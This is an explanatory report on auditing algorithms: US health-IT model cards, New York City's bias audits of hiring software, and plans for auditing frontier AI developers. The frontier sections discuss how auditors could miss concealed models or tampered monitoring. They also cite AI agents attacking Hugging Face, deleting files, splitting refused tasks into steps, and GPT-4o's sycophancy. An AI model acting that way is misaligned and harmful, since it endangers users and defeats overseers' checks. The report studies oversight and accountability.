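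The rule didn't require developers to include predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers who did had to give users enough information to judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe. From January 2025, a sepsis alarm had to come with 31 "source attributes". These included who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

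The attributes included the intended use and "cautioned out-of-scope use". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that users had to be able to access this information, in plain language, from within the software. Few voluntary model cards cover any risks, so a compulsory entry was a real change, although a hospital could still ignore it.

The entry could also be only as good as the developer's knowledge. After the comparison of nine hospitals, an honest entry for the original sepsis model might have warned against relying on it where many patients have cancer. Epic could hardly have written that warning in 2018, when few hospitals had used the model. A deployer's test can therefore improve the developer's warnings if the deployer reports what it finds.

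The federal government is now withdrawing the requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* summarizes a rule that the health department's technology office proposed in December 2025, which would "fully remove" what the office called AI model cards. The California Attorney General compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal. The office then dropped much of its wider plan, abolishing 14 of the 34 certification requirements it had wanted to abolish (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). But the final rule, announced on 26 October 2026, still eliminates the model cards, and according to Nonalgorithmic it also ends the duty to manage risks.

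The change takes effect by 1 January 2027. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that removing unnecessary requirements will save developers work, bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. But a hospital with more products to choose from has more need of comparable information about them. The expected savings that Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* are for the whole rule, so they don't show how much the model cards cost.

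Developers may keep publishing the information, and hospitals may still ask for it before they buy. A large health system can require it in the contract and then test the model itself. A rural hospital that already keeps all its records in one company's software has little bargaining power and is also the kind least able to run its own test.

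## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an outside auditor check the software for bias by sex and race. The law gives auditors a fixed list of calculations, whereas Michigan Medicine decided for itself what to test its sepsis alarm for. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

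### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a candidate for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, gave that phrase a narrow meaning. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the employer must do at least one of three things:

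1. rely on the software's output alone
2. give the output more weight than any other criterion
3. use the output to overrule a conclusion it reached by other means, such as a recruiter's judgement.

The employer must commission the audit, even if it rents the software from a vendor. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, attribute this mainly to the city's limited jurisdiction, since few vendors are headquartered there. The auditor must be an independent third party with no financial stake in the employer or the software's success, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

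An employer may not use the software if its latest audit is more than a year old. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the summary to include the number of applicants in each group. The employer must also tell applicants in the city that it uses the software and which qualifications the software assesses. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law doesn't specify whether each applicant counts as a separate violation.

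### The impact ratio

Suppose the warehouse employer's 400 applicants are 200 men, 150 women and 50 people who did not state their sex. The software recommends some of them for interview:

| | Applied | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 40 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Women | 150 | 24 | 16% | 0.8 |

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, so the women's ratio is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio is exactly at that threshold, and would have been 0.77 if the software had recommended 23 of them. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial group and each combination of sex and race, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2%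 of the data.

The table leaves out the 50 applicants of unknown sex, although the employer must disclose how many there are. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such applicants could change the results. If all 50 were women and the software rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 24 out of 200, or 12%, and their ratio would fall to 0.6. If the software recommended all 50 instead, the women's rate would be 37%, nearly twice the men's.

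If the software gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the recruiter phones the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are only a third as likely as men to get a call. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the median measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

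### Questions outside the audit

The audit doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees, so software that chose applicants at random would get impact ratios close to 1, given enough applicants. One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that bias can't be evaluated without considering whether the scores are valid. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an interview app that gave a journalist 6 out of 9 for English competency when she tested it by answering only in German.

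The audit also doesn't cover age or disability. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal case alleging that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. That software could still have had good impact ratios for sex and race.

The auditor under Local Law 144 measures one kind of difference between groups. The auditor does not consider whether the employer should use such software for this job at all, and has no say in whether the employer may use it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a federal commission and the city's Commission on Human Rights enforce those, not DCWP.

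An auditor can offer more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, adds checks on the company's governance and risk assessment, because calculations alone can miss harm. But an employer that only wants to comply has no reason to pay for these extra checks.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

Each employer judges for itself whether its software meets one of the three conditions. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion". If the warehouse employer gives equal weight to the software's ranking, experience and a recruiter's impression, the ranking doesn't outweigh any other criterion, so the employer needs no audit. If it raises the ranking's weight to 40% and lowers the other two to 30% each, it needs an audit, although the software is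 the same. Applicants can't see these weights, and employers usually hire an auditor only after deciding that the law applies.

Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition so far that most companies considered their software exempt.

Employers that agree the law applies to them still have some choice over what the auditor examines. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process.

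Employers also have a financial reason to decide they are exempt. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a regulator or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law would cost at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for a single violation), while a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer's lawyer might reasonably consider it safer not to publish.

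### What researchers found on employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as if they were looking for a job. The students covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and giving employers a chance to correct them, the researchers counted 18 employers with a posted audit (5%) and 13 with a notice to applicants (3%). Eleven employers had both.

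These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might consider itself exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse jobs. It also included employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, which could make the 5% too high. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices emailed to applicants.

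Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

Many of the audits revealed little about the employer that posted them. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit containing little or none of its own data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator.

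In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%, which is still high enough that readers have reason to doubt a good ratio.

Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were publishing mainly good results, because only nine of the 386 ratios in their audits were below 0.8. Several auditors had told Groves and colleagues that clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. But in the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure isn't directly comparable with the first, since one audit contains many ratios, but it shows that some employers do publish unfavourable results. Neither collection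 can show how many bad results stayed private.

### Auditors without the data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The employer has to provide an audit, and DCWP states in its guidance that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". But the vendor built the software and often holds the information the auditor needs. The employer may therefore lack the evidence for the audit it must provide, much as the applicants suing Workday found evidence divided between the vendor and its customers.

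The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The researchers identified four kinds of auditor, so two employers could both buy a "bias audit" and get different services. Local Law 144 never mentions the four-fifths rule, but nine interviewees said they had to address it to satisfy their clients, even though they considered it a flawed target.

Auditors would profit from a law that gave them more access and work, so they are not neutral sources. Some firms that had published audits also declined to take part. But the gaps in the published audits fit the interviewees' complaints about access.

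### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

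DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the agency. Better call handling would only partly solve the problem, because an employer that considers itself exempt won't tell applicants that software ranked them, and they may not know they have anything to complain about.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software where appropriate. The demonstrations could matter more than a closer reading of posted audits, because an investigator who watches a recruiter use the software's ranking can judge how much it influences the decision.

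WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has also given the agency more money, staff and technical expertise, and that Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before a City Council hearing on AI in October. Local Law 144 would be an obvious law to enforce, since Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it when they published in 2025.

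New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including hiring software, affect employees.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). New York City's Local Law 144 does not itself prohibit discrimination, so an employer breaks it only by failing to audit, publish or notify.

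### The case for a narrow audit

A short, fixed list has advantages. If every auditor calculates the same ratio, people can compare results across employers and years. The calculation needs only a few counts, so it should be cheap. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software from their auditing firm, Eticas, that automates much of the work. The ratio is also hard to dispute, whereas a broad opinion on whether software is fair depends on the judgement of an auditor the employer pays.

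The audits have been hard to compare. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio above 1 in 54% of them, which is impossible under the official definition. Auditors had generally disagreed about which group to use for comparison. In 62% of audits, the researchers could not identify the job the software was for. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address.

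But the fixed formula also made some of these mistakes easy to catch. Anyone can see that a ratio of 1.2 is wrong, even without access to the software, while an auditor's mistaken opinion about fairness could go unnoticed. This is a good reason to keep the calculation, require a standard format, and put every report in one public register.

Impact ratios are easy to calculate only once the auditor has the data. The results are indisputable, but employers can avoid them by arguing that they don't need an audit. The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had stopped using hiring software even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for the recruiters who make the decisions instead.

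Wright and colleagues would require audits of any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, so employers would no longer decide which systems are covered. The warehouse employer would then need an audit whether the ranking counted for a third of the decision or all of it. The rule would also cover some software that hardly affects who gets hired, and employers would have one less reason to reduce their reliance on software. But under the present rule, an employer benefits from claiming to rely on it less, whether or not the claim is true.

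## Audits of the most advanced models

New York City's bias auditors check one kind of product with one fixed calculation. A general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products, so its auditors must first decide what to examine. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) proposed three separate audits: one of the company that trains the model, one of the model itself, and one of each product built on it. They knew of no earlier published plan of this kind for language models. They drew on 126 documents about AI auditing and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers.

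### Three layers of audit

1. In a governance audit, the auditor examines the developer. This means reviewing how the company manages quality and risk, compiling a dated record of how it built and tested the model, and mapping who is responsible for what.
2. In a model audit, the auditor tests the model after its main training and before its release. The tests should cover at least how well it performs, how it copes with unexpected inputs, how easily someone could extract its training data, and how truthful it is.
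3. In an application audit, the auditor examines a product built on the model. The auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the developer's intended uses, then studies its effects on people, both before launch and while it is in use.

The governance auditor needs the most access, including to the developer's premises, staff, internal documents and training data. The model auditor needs access to the model and its training data but not to the company's internal processes. The application auditor can often work from the product's inputs and outputs and from public documents. New York's bias auditors often struggled to get data, even though application audits, which need the least access, should be the easiest to arrange.

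Audits also differ in how open-ended the auditor's questions are. A compliance auditor checks whether a fixed list of requirements is met, while a risk auditor asks what could go wrong and whether anyone is managing it. New York's bias audit is a compliance audit, so it doesn't check whether the software picks good employees. A risk auditor could raise that question, but two risk auditors might look for different problems and produce results that can't be compared.

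Mökander and colleagues defend seven claims about how to audit language models:

1. Compliance audits alone are not enough, because standards for language models barely existed in 2023 and one model can serve many fields with different rules.
2. The auditors must come from outside, because internal auditors may side with their colleagues and managers may ignore advice that threatens sales.
3. Developers and auditors must cooperate, because developers have most of the information and expertise.
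4. Auditors must examine both the company and its technology, because some problems, such as poor choices of training data, start long before anyone builds a product.
5. Technical audits need new methods, because the old ones assumed a system with one well-defined job.
6. Auditors should test the model itself to find and publicise its limits, because its developer knows little about how others will use it.
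7. Some auditing must continue after release, because models and the conditions around them change.

Auditors have more to check against than they did in 2023, because the EU now has rules for general-purpose models. But the code of practice for the most powerful models concentrates on a few serious dangers, so an auditor who checked only compliance with it would miss most everyday failures.

### One use, followed through the layers

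Suppose a city council builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model to tell residents which benefits they can claim.

The model's developer warns in its documentation that the model may give outdated figures and that nobody has tested it on benefits rules. The governance auditor checks that these warnings are based on real tests and that a named person is responsible for keeping them up to date.

The model auditor tests the model independently. Mökander and colleagues recommend tests such as TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on 38 subjects, but caution that even a strong score doesn't show that a model is truthful in a specialised field. The auditor might discover that the model invents rules or misunderstands badly spelled questions, but checking its knowledge of every country's benefits would be impractical.

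The application auditor can check the rules that matter to this council. The auditor first confirms that the developer permits the use, then tests the chatbot on invented claimants whose entitlements an experienced adviser has already worked out. The auditor also checks that the council has allowed for the developer's warning about outdated figures, for example by connecting the chatbot to the current rules.

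A year later, the government raises the amount that carers may earn without losing their allowance. The council updates its documents, but the chatbot sometimes repeats the old limit from its training and tells carers not to apply. A carer who doesn't apply has no refusal to appeal against and doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The council or its auditor will therefore find the failure only by comparing a sample of the chatbot's recorded answers with the current rules. The developer is unlikely to notice, because it isn't following changes to carers' allowances.

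Under the three-layer proposal, the application auditor's records go back to the developer, which should use them to improve the model and revise its model card. Other councils can then read the warning. The next governance auditor checks that the developer has a way to receive such reports and act on them. This route could be much faster than academic publishing. Michigan Medicine's findings about its sepsis alarm appeared in a journal 20 months after the last hospital stay in the data.

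The public should get at least a summary of an application audit. But a carer who trusted the chatbot is unlikely to read one, so the council should also search its records and write to the people who got wrong advice.

### How the choice of judge changes the audit

An auditor of this chatbot would do different work depending on who has the final say over what it may be used for.

| Who decides | What the auditor examines | When | Access needed | Standard |
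|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the developer's stated limits match its evidence | Before release and after major changes | Internal documents, staff and the model | The developer's own policy, and any law that applies |
| Auditor | Whether the model is fit for release or for a particular use | Before release, with the power to delay it | As much as the developer has | A pass mark set by someone with the authority to do so |
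| Deployer | How the product works in its setting | Before launch and throughout its use | The product, its records and the outcomes | The rules of the field, such as benefits law |

If the developer decides where its model must not be used, it can pass an audit by promising very little. For example, a developer that warns only that its chatbot "may make mistakes" has kept its word no matter what the chatbot tells carers.

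If the auditor decides, an elected body should still set the pass mark, such as how many carers in 1,000 the chatbot may wrongly discourage.

If the deployer decides, the auditor can use benefits law as the standard, but someone must repeat the work for every council. Partly for such practical reasons, Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for every developer and use application audits more selectively. They also suggest that developers could require an application audit as a condition of using their models, in which case a council would need one even if no law required it.

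They do not settle who should carry out the audits, and describe five possibilities:

- private firms that the developer chooses and pays, as in financial auditing
- a government agency, like the one that approves medicines in the United States
- an industry body funded by its members
- non-profit organisations funded by grants and donations
- an international organisation, like the one that audits nuclear medicine.

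Private firms have reason to keep up with new technology, but they also need to stay on good terms with their clients. A government agency would be more independent and consistent, but it could be slow, and other countries might not accept its judgement. The proposal leaves the choice open but encourages like-minded developers to set up and fund an independent industry body. It also leaves open how to make anyone act on an auditor's findings. If a council received a damning report on its chatbot, for example, the proposal does not establish who could make the council switch it off.

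### Auditing the developer as a whole

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a much more detailed plan for frontier companies, meaning those whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or certify AI products, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in more auditing.

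Under their plan, outside auditors get extensive but secure access to confidential information. They verify what the developer says about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They look for four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as an agent deleting important files
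- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harm that develops through people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

The last category covers much of what the families suing OpenAI allege. The plan also requires tests to resemble real use. An auditor following it would have had good reason to test how GPT-4o handled self-harm in long conversations.

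The plan covers developers and their own products but leaves out companies that only deploy other companies' models. Its auditors would examine ChatGPT, but not the council's chatbot, unless the council had significantly extended what the underlying model could do. The plan also mostly leaves out open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers because improving a model benefits every product built on it. They argue that an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, but they accept that particular settings need their own assessments.

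The argument for auditing the whole company is that a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might approve the public chatbot and never learn of a more dangerous model that only staff can use. The company might add a tool or relax a filter after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation might still carry it out in small steps as an agent. The company might also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

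Auditors have to look at computing hardware and management as well as models. If a company can't account for how it used its computers, it may have trained a model that the auditor doesn't know about. Auditors can also interview staff to find out whether managers follow the written rules.

An auditor who examined only public products would have had no reason to test the unreleased OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the attack. An auditor who could interview staff might have heard those concerns in time, but someone would still have needed the power to act on them.

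### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At a higher level, the auditor has checked more and taken less on trust, but the model isn't necessarily safer.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed models, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
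| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the inside of key systems, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any record or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
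| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's account of itself. The auditor might typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This result is weak evidence of what a more skilled or patient attacker could get from the system.

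An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests to confirm that it ran them as described. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the outputs to check that customers are using the same model the auditor tested. In one example, the auditor confirms that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular product. This would be useful to a deployer, which normally has no way to check such a claim.

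At AAL-3, the auditor can follow major decisions as the company makes them and is very likely to be right. AAL-4 is meant for readers who would still have reason to doubt the audit because they expect the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat. Its methods come partly from arms control, and one possible use is to verify a future agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier system and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by about mid-2026. They were much less certain about the top two levels, which might be possible in early and late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. The costs are also rough estimates.

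These levels were well above common practice. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and companies took part voluntarily. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first assessments to qualify as AAL-1.

Even an AAL-4 auditor might know nothing about carers' allowances. Greater access to the developer makes the findings about the developer more certain, but it doesn't show what a council has built or whether its residents get the right advice.

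### Audits that expire

An annual auditor would probably have missed OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which the company began withdrawing within days. Findings about fast-changing systems can become misleading just as quickly, so Brundage and colleagues match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes:

1. Auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year.
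2. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident triggers a separate review.
3. Software continuously monitors the behaviour and settings of systems in use, and alerts the auditor when they change.

Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and kind of deployment it covers. If one of these changed significantly, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed the change. By contrast, an employer in New York can rely on a bias audit for a year even if the vendor updates the software the next day.

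Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but AI auditors have not agreed on any. If every small update triggered a review, auditors could not keep up. Monitoring software also detects only what someone has programmed it to measure, so an auditor who relied on OpenAI's own release tests would have missed the sycophancy too.

### When the audited company pays

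An auditor of frontier models risks losing a client to a more lenient rival, as other auditors do, but it also depends on the developer for access. After an unfavourable report, it could lose both income and the chance to examine the next model. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous accounting frauds, as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

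They recommend several safeguards:

- Lead auditors own no direct stake in the company, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs.
- Audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting.
- People who move between auditing and the companies they audit wait for a period first.
- Standard contracts make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.
- No single client provides a large share of an audit firm's income.

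The last safeguard would be difficult to apply because there are few frontier developers. In other industries, one client can typically provide no more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. An auditor with six clients who all paid the same would get about 17% from each. It could take on other work to lower that share, or regulators could set a higher limit. There are also few experts, and many hold shares in AI companies. If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would therefore let recent employees of a developer contribute to an audit as specialists, but not lead it.

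These measures reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. For the lower levels, the plan calls for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, before the industry gets used to the current arrangement.

The plan also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The AI version could inspect audits, withdraw an auditor's accreditation and set standards for the government to approve. Private auditors would carry out most audits because few governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. If a developer refused access without good reason, the auditor would be entitled to draw unfavourable conclusions.

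### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

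1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also ensures that models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
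4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

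Under these deadlines, companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without a standard to check against. The company might ask the auditor to help write one, and the auditor would then be judging its own work.

If an auditor finds a serious danger, the accord lets the company decide how to respond. Its board can delay a release or order repairs, and an independent committee may be more willing to do so than the managers who built the model. But a board answers to the company's owners, while much of the danger falls on other people. Duball reports that the administration announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The task force includes powerful officials, such as its chair, the director of national intelligence, and a vice chair, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.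 But the accord creates no new legal requirements for them to enforce.

The earlier voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had similar gaps. O'Brien and Miller noted that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Avani Desai (2026) makes a related criticism in *Schellman CEO*, pointing out that the new accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, one at AAL-2 and the other weaker than AAL-1. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and the accreditation she recommends would probably help established firms like hers. Her criticism still fits the commitments as reported.

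Some critics outside the auditing business want more than better auditors. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who is sceptical of trusting self-policing so much. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told reporters that reducing the harm requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. If Pascal is right, a stricter definition of an auditor would not solve the main problem, because a company under pressure to release its next model could still ignore the auditor's report.

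The accord allows its steps to be made law later. For now, the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. The vice president made this clear on the day of the signing, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Congress was also deadlocked on AI legislation, Duball reports.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already regulate frontier developers. As passed in 2025, SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. Brundage and colleagues judge that both laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither covers harm from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence, so an auditor who checked only compliance with these laws could miss the dangers at issue in many of the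 ChatGPT lawsuits.

### How much an auditor can settle

Neither auditors nor developers can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Mökander and colleagues accept this, so they would test a model on several possible uses before release and examine actual products afterwards. An auditor who has worked with several developers may recognise a failure that one of them has not yet seen. But if a council caseworker starts pasting claimants' letters into a chatbot without telling anyone, neither the developer's auditor nor the council's will know to test for it. That is a good reason to examine how council staff actually work, in addition to auditing the model.

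An auditor who spends months working with a developer's safety team and helping it fix problems may come to see the team's work as partly their own, which could make them less willing to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues reply that penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, test aggressively while still cooperating. They also propose keeping the auditor's test questions from the developer so that it can't train its model on them. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft report, but the auditor would record any objections and send unresolved disputes to a procedure such as arbitration.

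These rules protect one audit's findings better than they protect the auditor's future access. Under a voluntary accord, a developer can accept a harsh report and invite a different auditor the next year. A law that required developers to admit any auditor an oversight body assigns would remove that option. It would also give the oversight body a great deal of power, so someone would need to check how it chose auditors.

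Deployers can also mistake a passed audit for permission to use a model. Many people believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud. Auditors promise much less, but decades of professional standards have not corrected the mistake. Desai warns that customers might similarly take a favourable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, exclusions and assurance level, which would help careful readers. But they also expect audits to help companies that adopt AI show in court that they took reasonable care, which gives deployers a reason to interpret a pass broadly.

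A court should therefore ask whether the auditor examined the use that caused the harm. If the council's chatbot turned away thousands of carers, an audit that found the model resistant to cyberattacks would be no defence.
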